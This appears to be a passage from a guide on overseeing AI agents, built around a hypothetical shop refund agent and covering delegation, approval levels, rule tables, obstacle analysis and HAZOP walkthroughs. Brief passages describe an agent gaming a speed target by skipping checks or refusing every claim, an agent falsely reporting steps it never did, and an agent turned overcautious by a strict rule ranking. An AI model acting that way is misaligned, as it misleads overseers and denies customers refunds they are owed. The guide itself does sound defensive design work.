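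To follow the rule, the payments agent must be able to identify who authorized each request. South and colleagues propose a delegation token that builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use for access and login. The person who delegates signs the token. It identifies that person and the agent, and can include the limits on the agent's authority, the expiry time and where to check for revocation. A service that receives the token can confirm all of this before it acts. However, a valid token shows only that someone granted the authority, not that the facts behind the request are true, such as whether the kettle is broken.

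Some systems use cryptography so that each further delegation can narrow a permission but never widen it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that the original scope may still depend on a model. If the model chooses too wide a scope, the cryptography will enforce it anyway.

The rule also doesn't limit combined spending, which is the same problem as with split refunds. If the refund agent has $20,000 a day and creates three helpers, each with a budget of $20,000, no helper has more than its delegator, but together they can spend $60,000. The helpers need either separate shares of the agent's budget or a common counter.

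Revoking authority is more complicated when several chains of authorisation lead to the same agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a design called VERA, in which access to a shared agent continues as long as at least one independent chain remains valid. This keeps supplier payments running when the shop suspends refunds. But if the head of customer service and the head of finance had both authorised the refund agent to use the payments agent, it could still do so after one of them suspended their authorisation. Whoever suspends an authorisation therefore needs to see every chain that remains.

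Agents can all stay within their permissions and still lose sight of the original purpose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, borrows the idea of a "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. In a long chain, each agent may comply with a request that looks acceptable while a small misunderstanding passes from one to the next. For example, the refund agent might ask a photograph agent whether a kettle is damaged, and the photograph agent might correctly answer yes. If neither agent is assigned to check that the kettle is the customer's, the payments agent could send money based on a picture from the internet.

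Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is so ambiguous that they should challenge it or refer it to a person. They say this may be difficult because models tend to follow instructions and agree with whoever gives them. Their paper proposes how delegation should work, so the shop shouldn't count on an agent to raise such doubts unless tests have shown that it does.

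### Levels of autonomy

Having a person approve every action would seem to avoid most of these difficulties. IMDA treats this as one end of a scale with four levels of human involvement. The table applies the levels to the refund agent, assuming that each claim takes five steps and ends in a refund, and that one claim in ten is for more than $100.

| IMDA's level | What a person does for the refund agent | Approvals per day |
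|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every step | 5,000 |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves each refund and each email, and can step in at any time | 2,000 |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves refunds over $100 | 100, plus failures |
| Agent operates, human observes | Audits claims afterwards | None |

At 20 seconds each, 5,000 approvals would take almost 28 hours, so the shop would need about four people doing nothing else. Most of those approvals would be for actions such as reading the refund policy.

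The shop can choose a different level for each type of decision. It could let the agent read orders freely, require approval for refunds over $100 and audit a sample of emails. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, works in a similar way. By default, it reads files without asking, needs approval to edit them in each session, and needs approval to run commands. An approval for a command can be permanent, which saves time but also authorises commands that nobody has seen yet. In IMDA's example, a developer approves a pattern for fetching documentation, and a similar command later fetches the documentation but also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can ask again about a suspicious command, but only if the system recognises it as suspicious.

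Levels can also change over time. The World Economic Forum advises starting with narrow permissions and widening them only when evaluation and live operation support it. The shop might require approval above $50 in the first month and move to $100 if duty managers rarely disagree with the agent. Rare disagreement is good evidence only if the managers actually check the agent's decisions.

### Approval fatigue and the placing of checkpoints

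A familiar objection to requiring approval for everything is that people who approve hundreds of similar requests may stop reading them, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) similarly argues that constant approval can lead to habituation and superficial consent. It cites research by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which people were more willing to accept an AI recommendation when checking it took more effort than relying on it.

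The evidence for this advice is weaker than its wording might suggest. South and colleagues, Shi and DiFranzo, and the World Economic Forum rely on earlier research and practical experience, and none of them reports an experiment that measured how many wrong agent actions reviewers let through as the number of requests grew. The effect is plausible, but these works provide no basis for setting a safe number of approvals per hour.

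The shop can measure how often its own staff miss the agent's errors. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how long they take, because few rejections and very quick answers may be signs of rubber-stamping. But a good agent would also have few rejections. The Forum suggests exercises with known answers, which avoid this ambiguity. If the shop mixes 20 deliberately wrong refunds into a week's requests, without letting any of them go through, and the duty managers catch 12, it knows that they miss about two in five errors of that kind.

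Shi and DiFranzo conclude that attention should go where it can still prevent serious harm: before steps that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects someone other than the user. A checkpoint after a payment or an email is too late to stop it. For the refund agent, this means requiring approval before `issue_refund` and `send_email`, but not before the reading steps. Tomašev and colleagues also call for stricter controls on irreversible tasks. If no approver is available, IMDA recommends refusing the action by default, so a large refund requested at night would wait until morning.

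Reviewing fewer decisions can catch more errors if the reviewer is more attentive and the selected decisions contain enough of the errors. Suppose 10 of the day's 1,000 refunds are wrong. A tired reviewer who checks all 1,000 might catch 30% of the errors, or three. A more attentive reviewer who checks only the 100 riskiest refunds might catch 80% of the errors among those. If the 100 contain five errors, the second reviewer catches four. If they contain only three, the second reviewer catches two or three, and checking everything would have been slightly better. With these invented rates, selective review catches more errors only if the selected refunds contain more than 37.5% of them. It may still save more money below that point, because the selected refunds are larger.

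Shi and DiFranzo accept part of this objection. They argue that when people stop supervising each step, the work of verification moves into the permissions, records, checks and means of repair around the agent, which someone has to build. They examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, to see how clearly each described these parts. Forty clearly described how the agent used tools and 37 how its actions were recorded, but only six were clear about where the checkpoints were and two about how to recover from a mistake. The sample favoured documents with more technical detail, and it can't show what controls companies keep private or how often agents fail. Still, the findings suggest that a shop buying an agent should ask the supplier exactly where a person can stop it.

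A checkpoint before payment also works only if the screen shows the duty manager enough to spot a mistake. If the agent has read the wrong order, a request to "refund $60 for order 1182" will look normal. The manager needs to see the customer's message and photograph next to the order, in a form short enough to read.

Some errors never reach such a checkpoint. When the agent wrongly refuses a claim, there is no payment to approve, and if routine emails go out without approval, only the customer sees the refusal. Staff can find these cases by reviewing a random sample of the claims that nobody checked, including refusals. Reviewing 20 a day would cover 600 claims in a month. This review comes too late to stop a bad refund, but staff can still pay a customer the agent wrongly refused.

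## Checking the agent's goals for gaps and contradictions

The register of decision rights lets the refund agent pay for damaged items, but the agent still has to know which claims to pay, refuse or refer to someone else. It decides using its goal specification, which for the shop consists of the agent's instructions, the refund policy page, the limits in the register and a few sample emails. Several people wrote these at different times, and perhaps nobody has read them together.

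A specification is complete if it prescribes a response for every foreseeable situation, and consistent if it never prescribes incompatible responses to the same situation. When an ordinary program reaches a case its developers forgot, it often stops with an error, so they can find the problem. An agent usually carries on and does something plausible, so a gap or contradiction can go unnoticed for months.

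### A decision table for refunds

Suppose the shop's documents amount to three rules:

1. Refund claims made within 30 days.
2. Refund damaged items at any date.
3. Escalate anything over $200 without refunding it.

Each rule seems reasonable. To check them together, the team turns them into yes/no conditions and lists every combination. Three conditions give eight (2³) cases.

| Within 30 days? | Damaged? | Over $200? | What the rules prescribe | Result |
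|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Refund (rules 1 and 2) | Consistent |
| Yes | No | No | Refund (rule 1) | Consistent |
| No | Yes | No | Refund (rule 2) | Consistent |
| No | No | No | Nothing | No rule |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Refund (rules 1 and 2); escalate without refunding (rule 3) | Conflict |
| Yes | No | Yes | Refund (rule 1); escalate without refunding (rule 3) | Conflict |
| No | Yes | Yes | Refund (rule 2); escalate without refunding (rule 3) | Conflict |
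| No | No | Yes | Escalate without refunding (rule 3) | Consistent |

The rules are consistent in four cases, conflict in three and don't cover one. The uncovered case is a customer who changes their mind about a $40 toaster on day 45. The conflicts all involve expensive items, such as a $300 coffee machine that arrived broken last week. The payment tool rejects anything over $200, but an agent that follows the first rule could still email the customer that the money is on its way. The third rule isn't written as an exception to the others, though most people would guess that it is one, and a language model may guess the same.

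The team could settle the conflicts by stating that the third rule overrides the other two, and fill the gap by adding "refuse claims made after 30 days". Checking the table again shows that the new rule has caused a new conflict. If a kettle arrived cracked and the customer reports it on day 40, one rule tells the agent to refund it and another tells the agent to refuse. The new rule has to be narrower. It also helps to put the rules in order and have the agent stop at the first one that applies:

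1. If the amount is over $200, escalate without refunding.
2. If the claim is within 30 days or the item is damaged, refund.
3. If the claim is late and the item is undamaged, refuse.

The first line now covers the four expensive cases, the second covers three more, and the third covers the toaster, so every case has exactly one response.

Each new condition doubles the table. Under the register, the agent already has to escalate if the order has an earlier refund or the photograph doesn't match the claim, and adding those two conditions makes 32 cases. Ten conditions make 1,024, too many for a person to check carefully. *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, a paper on if-then tables for software, describes an automatic check that can find such errors before anyone builds the system. The check uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical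 conditions. Somebody still has to translate the shop's documents into conditions, which is easy for "over $200" and much harder for "damaged".

### Complete only for the situations on the list

Suppose a customer waits five weeks for a $60 kettle that never arrives, then asks for a refund. The claim is late, the amount is under $200, and nobody has reason to call the kettle damaged, so the agent refuses under the repaired rules.

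A reviewer looking for gaps would miss this claim because the table has no empty row for it. The team never listed non-delivery as a condition, so the agent treats a lost parcel like a return of an unwanted item. A table can cover every combination of its listed conditions and still give a bad answer in a situation nobody thought of. To find missing conditions, the team can read a few hundred old claims and note any fact that changed what staff did. It can also add a final row telling the agent to refer any claim the other rows don't describe to staff, though the agent won't always recognise such a claim.

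The yes/no columns also don't show where people disagree about what a term means. The thirty days could run from the order or from delivery. The $200 could refer to the broken item or to everything in the parcel. "Damaged" might include a kettle that worked for a month and failed on day 31, which the shop sometimes wants to refund. Each term needs a definition, preferably with one example that barely qualifies and one that narrowly fails to.

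### Obstacle analysis

A decision table checks what the agent should do, but not whether doing it achieves the goal. An agent can correctly decide to refund a cracked kettle, and the customer may still not receive the money. Obstacle analysis, a method from requirements engineering, asks what could prevent each goal from being met. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, by van Lamsweerde and Letier, says that first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. In one of its examples, a scientific journal wants every review back within four weeks, but a reviewer may have the wrong deadline in mind, the request may get lost, or the author's file may not open. *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, by Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, likewise attributes many missing requirements to people assuming an over-ideal system and poorly anticipating what could go wrong with it.

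The formal definition has two parts. Given a set of facts about the world, Dom, a condition O is an obstacle to a goal G if:

- {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G, meaning that O and the facts together imply that the goal fails
- {O, Dom} ⊭ false, meaning that O doesn't contradict the facts, so it could actually happen

A set of obstacles O₁, …, Oₙ is complete if the facts about the domain (Dom) guarantee the goal (G) whenever none of the obstacles occurs. In logical notation, this is {¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G.

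This definition makes the dependence on known facts explicit. Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate it with an example based on a real aircraft incident. The goal is for reverse thrust to be available whenever the plane is moving along the runway. The software makes it available when the wheels are turning, on the assumption that a plane moving along the runway has turning wheels. The assumption fails if the wheels aren't out, if they are blocked or if the plane is aquaplaning on a wet surface. Those three obstacles form a complete set only if nothing else can stop the wheels from turning. Logic alone can't establish that, so someone who knows about aircraft wheels has to judge it.

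For the refund agent, the team might choose the goal "a customer whose item arrived damaged has the money back within three days". These are some obstacles and possible remedies:

| Obstacle | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| The customer has closed the card account, and refunds may go only to the original card | Staff pay by bank transfer |
| The day's refunds have reached the $20,000 cap | Pay the waiting claims first the next morning, and raise the cap in January |
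| The payment service doesn't reply, so the tool won't pay again | Finance staff check with the provider the same day |
| The amount is over $200 and no duty manager works at weekends | Promise three working days instead |
| The customer can't take a photograph | Accept the courier's damage report |
| The agent has found the wrong order | Ask the customer to confirm the item before paying |

The first four obstacles come from the shop's own safeguards. The team set these limits to prevent losses, and the limits are probably still worth having, but each will sometimes delay an honest customer's refund. The team would be unlikely to notice this in the register because it lists each limit next to the decision it restricts rather than next to the goals it affects.

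The remedies draw on several strategies in van Lamsweerde and Letier's list. Confirming the item makes the obstacle less likely, a bank transfer gives the job to someone else, and "three working days" relaxes the goal. Paying waiting claims first accepts the obstacle and limits the harm. Van Lamsweerde and Letier advise against choosing a remedy too early because an obstacle may turn out to affect other goals. They also recommend searching exhaustively for obstacles to safety and security goals and spending less time on lower-priority goals. For the shop, "never send a customer's address to a stranger" deserves more time than "reply in a friendly tone".

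Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried their techniques on London's ambulance dispatch system. Accounts of its failures were already public, so the case shows that the techniques can identify realistic obstacles, but it is weaker evidence that a team would have found them before the failures happened.

### Targets that depart from the goal

In the runway example, turning wheels stand in for a plane moving on the ground because they are easier to detect. Organisations also choose measurable targets to represent their goals. The shop wants to treat customers fairly without losing money to false claims. This is hard to measure, so a manager might tell the agent to close claims quickly instead.

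Suppose 900 of the day's 1,000 claims take two minutes each, and the other 100 take a full day because the agent asks for a photograph and waits for it. The average closing time is (900 × 2 + 100 × 1,440) ÷ 1,000, or about 146 minutes. If the agent stops asking for photographs, the average falls to two minutes. The manager sees an improvement, but the shop has stopped checking whether anything is broken. The agent could reach the same average by immediately refusing all 100 claims. Some of those customers would complain again, and each new claim would count as another quick closure. GovTech gives a similar example of an agent that refunds every complaint to raise its resolution rate.

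This can happen even if the agent doesn't know about the target. If developers try two versions of the instructions and keep the one with the shorter closing time, they will choose the version that skips the photographs.

The team can find such problems at the design stage by looking for situations in which the agent meets the target but fails the goal. They can start by asking how an agent could meet the target with the least work. If it could do so by paying everyone or refusing everyone, the target needs changing. The shop could count a claim as closed only if the customer doesn't reopen it within two weeks, and report closing time next to the share of decisions that staff later judge wrong. These measures are still imperfect, since some customers will give up instead of reopening a claim. It is safer to leave closing time out of the agent's instructions and use it only to notice delays.

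### Contradictions in a specification of model behaviour

Companies that develop language models also write goal specifications, and these can contain the same faults as the shop's rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) searched for such faults by generating requests that set one value against another. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for the board saying, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve costs. A model has to choose between doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice.

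Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had three models write requests based on them. They also made versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. From the more than 410,000 resulting scenarios, they selected 300,000 varied ones and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each answer was scored from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

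Models from different companies might disagree simply because their developers want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied, and the majority verdict counted. The table gives the results for samples of 1,000 scenarios, where "flagged" means the judges found an answer non-compliant or ambiguous.

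| Sample | At least one of the five models flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The judges flagged all five answers as breaking the rules in 9.7% of the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models most, compared with 0.7% of those where the models disagreed least. If five different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. Zhang and colleagues read examples and found contradictions of this kind. Under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions, but dangerous help is also restricted. When a user asks for risky information with a plausible research purpose, a model can therefore break the rules whether it answers or refuses. As in the coffee machine problem, both rules are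 sensible, but neither is given priority.

Other disagreements came from unclear words. A parent asked for a home science course without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one that contained nothing false. One judge passed it, while another decided that leaving out established science broke the requirement to be factual. Zhang and colleagues also found requests for which very different answers all passed. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The specification had no rule that distinguished these more helpful refusals from the others.

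The results are good evidence that disagreement helps locate weak points in a specification, but not that most disagreements involve a contradiction. Even among the most divisive scenarios, at least one OpenAI model was not flagged about 90% of the time, so an acceptable answer usually existed. When all five were flagged, they may sometimes have shared a flaw from similar training. The judges were also inconsistent with one another. Any two agreed on about 68 to 77% of answers, and agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues checked only OpenAI's specification because they considered it the only detailed one available to the public. The most dangerous requests are underrepresented because the models often refused to write them. Since the scenarios were designed to force a conflict, the percentages don't apply to ordinary use.

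The shop can use the method on a small scale by giving 50 awkward claims and the written rules to two staff members, who work separately, and to two or three models. Where their decisions differ, the team should check the rule before blaming whoever seems wrong.

### Can common sense fill the gaps?

A developer might object that most of this work is unnecessary because language models have seen many refund policies and can guess that a limit on large refunds overrides a general promise to pay. Long lists of rules may even make an agent worse. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for both points.

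Yang and colleagues collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. At least one of three human reviewers had judged each requirement important. Each prompt stated ten of a task's requirements, and the researchers measured how often three models met the other ten. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The models did this for 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, which suggests that developers ask for a lot that models would do anyway.

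Models also followed requirements less reliably when the prompt contained more of them. They followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for a smaller Llama model. At 85%, an answer breaks almost three of the 19 on average. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but models followed many others less often without any obvious conflict.

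Reports of agent failures also give the objection some support, but it is uncertain. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) lists misunderstood goals among the possible causes of failure. The 1,196 failures it collected from GitHub were concentrated in carrying out actions and in tools and infrastructure, whereas failures described in research papers more often involved planning and reasoning. Li, Bahsoon and Chen caution that the difference may reflect what each source makes visible. People usually file a bug report when a tool crashes, but they may not when an agent politely refuses a customer it should have helped.

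Common sense is least reliable for conditional rules, which apply only in certain situations, and almost every refund rule the shop needs is conditional. Yang and colleagues found that models guessed 70.7% of unstated formatting requirements but only 22.9% of conditional ones. A model also can't infer from general knowledge what this shop wants to do about an undamaged toaster on day 45, because sensible shops have different policies.

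The guesses can also change when the model is updated. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 14% less likely to mention customer support. An agent that handles late claims sensibly in March may therefore handle them differently in June, even if the shop hasn't changed its instructions.

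In this small experiment, the researchers constructed the prompts and didn't observe developers at work. The main tasks had the models produce text rather than make payments. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well infer more requirements and handle longer lists, but they still won't be able to infer a choice that the shop has never made.

The objection is a good reason to keep instructions short, but a team can check many cases without writing a rule for each. The refund table has eight cases, and the repaired rules take only three lines. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a full list of requirements and testing all of them after every change of model, but including in the prompt only those that need to be stated. Their automatic method for choosing which to include improved accuracy by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The shop should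 probably still state any requirement whose failure would cost money, even if the current model meets it by default. At a later stage, it can shorten the prompt further by putting fixed limits in the payment tool.

### When to write a rule, state a priority or require a question

The shop should write a rule when it knows the right response and the agent can check the condition. For example, the agent can follow "Refund claims made within 30 days of delivery" because the delivery date is in the order record. Rules are most valuable before the agent makes a payment or sends an email, since nobody can reverse these actions.

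Ranking rules is better when two rules are each right but can conflict. Ten rules form 45 pairs that could conflict, and a single ranking settles all of them, including conflicts nobody foresaw. The calendar agent needed "keep appointments private" ranked above "explain every change". But a ranking doesn't help if the agent misunderstands the rules, and a strict one can make the agent too cautious, since an agent that puts "never pay a false claim" before everything else is safest refusing every claim.

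The agent should ask when someone else has a fact it needs and a wrong guess would do more harm than the delay. If a customer bought two kettles and one broke, the agent should ask the customer which one. It should ask the person named in the register, rather than the customer, whether the policy covers the damage, because the customer has an interest in the answer.

"Ask if you are unsure" is a weak instruction because the agent may not realise it should be unsure. Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which models often failed to notice that a request was ambiguous. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes earlier research in which chat systems responded to vague requests by hedging, refusing or asking for clarification. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that models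 frequently misstate their confidence and are sensitive to small changes in wording.

The instruction should therefore name something observable, such as two matching orders or a missing photograph. Ordinary software can check for these before the agent pays. Only the agent can judge whether a claim falls outside all the written rules, so it will sometimes miss such a claim.

Questions also take up staff time. If the agent refers one claim in ten to staff and each takes two minutes, the day's 100 questions will take more than three hours to answer. Staff should record the questions. If 30 of the 100 are about parcels that never arrived, the shop needs a rule for lost parcels.

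## Walking through the path step by step

In a walkthrough, the team follows one claim from the customer's first message to the claim's last effect, asking at each step what could go wrong. They judge each step against the repaired refund rules and don't need a working agent.

The energy industry uses similar exercises for jobs such as loading a fuel tanker. The Energy Institute, the industry's professional body, explains how to run them in its *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020). The guidance draws on earlier publications, practitioners' experience and case studies. These sources show that ordinary sites can carry out the method, but not how many accidents it prevents.

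### Running the session

The Energy Institute recommends that the group include someone who understands how the system should work and someone who knows how people really do the job. It also suggests inviting less experienced staff, who are less likely to share everyone else's assumptions. A facilitator leads the discussion and a recorder writes it down. For the refund agent, the group could be the developer who built the tools, an employee who handles refunds by hand, someone from finance and a recent recruit from customer service. The developer shouldn't be the facilitator, since the group is looking for faults in the developer's work.

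Before the session, the team should watch staff handle a few claims. This can reveal habits that people don't know they have and that no written procedure mentions. For example, a staff member might always check that the sender's name matches the name on the order. If nobody wrote that check down, the team probably didn't give it to the agent.

Four paths are enough for a first session:

- **A routine case:** the $60 kettle that arrived cracked.
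- **An exception:** the payment service doesn't reply.
- **An irreversible action:** a $90 refund for a blender, just below the amount that needs approval.
- **An action that affects a third party:** a customer gives an order number that belongs to someone else.

Each path should start well before the payment. The Energy Institute warns against treating the last step before an accident as the whole critical task. Engineers repairing a leaking gas main clamp the pipe late in the job, after they have located the leak and decided whether to work in the same excavation as the escaping gas. Similarly, the refund agent has already chosen an order by the time it calls `issue_refund`.

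In the session, one person plays the agent and reads out only what would be in its context at that moment. At each step, the group asks:

1. What has the agent read so far, and who wrote it?
2. What could it do next, and what do the rules prescribe?
3. How could this step go wrong?
4. How would anyone notice before the mistake takes effect?
5. If nobody notices, what happens, and to whom?

The recorder notes the step, the possible mistake, its causes and consequences, and any existing safeguard. The notes should also include the group's assumptions, such as "the courier reports damage within a day", so that someone can check them later. Each recommendation needs a person's name and a date. The group doesn't have to design every remedy during the workshop. The Energy Institute finds that workshop participants often struggle to identify good remedies because they stay focused on the error.

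A person playing the agent won't always choose what the agent would choose. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) points out that an agent's exact sequence of tool calls can vary between runs, even when the inputs are similar. Four walkthroughs therefore cover only four of the many possible paths. The group can cover a few more by identifying the agent's second most likely choice at each decision point and following it for a few steps. Once there is a prototype, the team should compare its traces with the walkthrough record.

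*ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots, raises the stronger objection that working through a fixed list of functions fundamentally fails when open-ended instructions determine what a robot does. This is a serious problem for a general assistant. It matters less for the refund agent, which has five tools and one job, although customers can still ask it for anything.

### Guidewords for a payment

Without prompts, it is hard to say how a step could go wrong. HAZOP provides prompts called guidewords. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, allows a team to study a single step in a procedure. The team writes down what the designers intend the step to do, lists its properties and applies each guideword to each property.

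The intention of `issue_refund` is to pay the right customer the price of the damaged item, once, after the agent has checked the claim. Its main properties are the amount, the recipient and the timing. In the standard, "no" means the intended result doesn't happen at all, "more" and "less" mean changes in quantity, and "other than" means something else happens instead. "Early" and "late" refer to clock time.

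| Guideword | What happens | Possible cause | Safeguard before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The customer doesn't get the money | The payment service doesn't reply | Staff take over after an hour |
| More | The agent pays $95 for a $60 kettle | It used the total for the order | None, because $95 is below every limit |
| Less | The agent pays $40 | It used this week's sale price | None, though the customer may complain |
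| Other than | The agent pays a different customer | The order number belongs to someone else | None |
| Early | The agent pays for a missing parcel that arrives the next day | It didn't wait for the courier to look for the parcel | None |
| Late | The customer gets the money twice | The daily cap delayed the refund, and the customer's bank had already reversed the charge | None |

The "other than" row involves one of the shop's safeguards. The register of decision rights allows the agent to send a refund only to the card used for the order. This stops a thief from diverting a refund to another card, but if the agent has found the wrong order, the same rule makes it send the money to a stranger.

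IEC has separate guidewords, "before" and "after", for the order of events. They lead to different questions, such as what happens if the agent pays before it looks at the photograph. "As well as" is useful for `send_email`, as it was for the calendar agent.

With five steps, three properties and six guidewords, each path produces 90 questions, so four paths produce 360. At three minutes each, the group would need 18 hours. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of this combinatorial explosion and adds that the results depend heavily on the analyst and on how well the team works together. The facilitator can reduce the work by choosing sensible combinations in advance, as IEC suggests. If the group applies the guidewords only to `issue_refund` and `send_email`, it has 144 questions to answer, which takes just over seven hours. Many of the answers will be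 the same on all four paths, so the session should be shorter than that.

The Energy Institute describes a looser approach, in which the facilitator introduces the guidewords at the start and then lets people describe mistakes from experience. This suits operators who have done a job for years, but nobody has that much experience with a new agent, so it is better to apply the guidewords systematically to the irreversible steps and then allow some free discussion.

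*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) notes that HAZOP assumes problems arise only from deviations, so guidewords can miss problems that occur without one. The group could work through the whole table without noticing the customer who claims for a tenth broken kettle, since the rules allow that payment.

### Error checklists for the steps before payment

Guidewords work well for an action with an amount, a recipient and a time, but many of the refund agent's mistakes will happen earlier, while it is reading and comparing. The Energy Institute's checklist of human errors, adapted from one by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers mistakes of this kind. The table applies some of the checklist's entries to the refund agent.

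| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Right check on the wrong object | The agent correctly applies the 30-day rule to the wrong order |
| Wrong check on the right object | It checks that the refund is under $200, but not whether the order already has one |
| Incomplete information | It misses a note that staff have already sent a replacement |
| Wrong selection | The customer bought two kettles, and it picks the undamaged one |
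| Wrong information communicated | It pays $60 and tells the customer $80 |
| Action omitted | It pays but never updates the record |

If an agent runs the right check on the wrong object, the mistake is especially easy to miss afterwards because the trace shows that the agent ran the check and the claim passed.

HSE also distinguishes slips, where someone means to do the right thing but presses the wrong button, from mistakes, where someone does the wrong thing believing it to be right. Training helps with mistakes but can't eliminate slips, which call for better design. The distinction applies only roughly to agents, but it can help in choosing a remedy. If the agent misunderstands "damaged", a clearer definition may help. If it finds the right price and then enters a different amount, telling it to be careful probably won't help much, so the payment tool should take the amount directly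 from the order.

A checklist made for people may miss errors that are specific to language models. Bellay and colleagues compared twelve well-known causes of human error with possible causes in agents. They matched fatigue, for example, with a task that needs more context than the model can process. They also describe an agent that completes only the first and last of five steps but reports completing all five. Their paper proposes a direction for research and doesn't test whether such a list finds more errors, but the false report is worth adding to the checklist. If the refund agent writes "photograph checked" in the order record without opening the photograph, a manager who relies on the note will be misled, so a log written by the tools is better evidence of what happened.

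### Following one wrong refund through seven stages

The prompts so far help the group find mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo propose a seven-stage check of whether an organisation could stop a particular action, account for it and correct it.

Suppose a customer named Daniel receives a cracked $60 kettle. His order number is 1128, but he types 1182, which belongs to Maria, who bought the same kettle that week. The agent reads Maria's order, sees that it matches Daniel's message and photograph, and refunds $60 to Maria's card. It writes "kettle arrived cracked" in her record and emails Daniel that his money is on the way.

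| Stage | Question | Daniel's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised the action, and for what? | The agent may refund damaged items, but Daniel had no right to claim on Maria's order |
| Action | Which change did the harm? | `issue_refund` paid Maria, and `update_record` put a false note in her record |
| Trace | What evidence links the request to its effect? | The trace contains Daniel's message, Maria's order and the payment |
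| Checkpoint | Where could someone still have stopped it? | Before the payment, but refunds under $100 need no approval |
| Validation | Who or what checked it, and using what evidence? | A second model read the agent's summary and Maria's order, and agreed |
| Recovery | How can the shop repair the damage? | It can pay Daniel, but Maria may keep the money |
| Contestation | How can the people affected get a review? | Daniel can complain; Maria doesn't know what happened |

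The path first fails at the permission step. The agent had the authority to make the refund, but nobody checked whether Daniel had any authority over the order. The remedy the team considered earlier, confirming the item with Daniel, wouldn't have helped because he and Maria had bought the same kettle.

The action and trace stages work well. A developer could work out in a few minutes what happened, but nobody has a reason to look yet. Having a manager approve every refund would probably have caught the mistake only if the manager saw Daniel's name next to Maria's. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that a checkpoint show the exact order and everyone affected.

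A person will probably first see the mistake a week later, when Daniel writes to ask where his money is. Order 1182 already has a refund, so a rule requires the agent to pass the claim to staff. Without that rule, it might have paid Maria again. Shi and DiFranzo don't count retrying a task as recovery, because repeating it can make the harm worse.

Maria has the weakest position. She may notice an unexplained $60, but the shop never wrote to her. If her own kettle breaks next month, the record will show she has already had a refund for it. Shi and DiFranzo want people in her position to be able to identify the action, find out who is responsible and get it corrected, without access to the agent.

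Two changes would fix most of this path. First, the shop could make `read_order` return an order only if the sender's email address matches the one on the order. This would have prevented the payment and kept Maria's details out of the agent's context. Some honest customers write from a second address or received the kettle as a gift, so the shop would have to send those claims to staff. Second, the shop could email the address on the order whenever it pays a refund. Maria would then hear about the payment the same day, although the email must not include Daniel's message or photograph.

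The seven questions are for actions with consequences, and Shi and DiFranzo don't recommend asking all of them each time an agent reads a page. They have not tested whether the controls they propose reduce harm.

### What public documents reveal about the seven stages

A shop that buys an agent will depend partly on its supplier for answers to these questions. Shi and DiFranzo's audit of 63 public documents suggests that published material often lacks them. One coder rated how clearly each document showed each function.

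| Function | Documents where it is clear | Documents where it is clear or partial |
|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation (how the agent acts through tools) | 40 | 55 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 60 |
| Checkpoint placement | 6 | 46 |
| Validator independence | 4 | 40 |
| Recovery | 2 | 40 |
| Contestability | 1 | 29 |

The coding rules were fairly strict. A general statement that a human is "in the loop" counted only as partial unless the document explained when the person steps in and for which actions. Running the same model again as a checker didn't automatically count as independent validation. The one clear case of contestability came from a general framework for AI design, not from a description of a working agent.

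Much of the gap depends on how one counts the partial answers. Counting them as clear barely changes the order but makes the gap much smaller. No second coder checked these judgements.

Shi and DiFranzo also used a purposive sample, choosing documents with enough technical detail to examine. Most were research papers, which rarely explain how a customer can complain. The audit therefore measures what is publicly visible, not whether the controls exist or work.

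### An event tree for the refund checks

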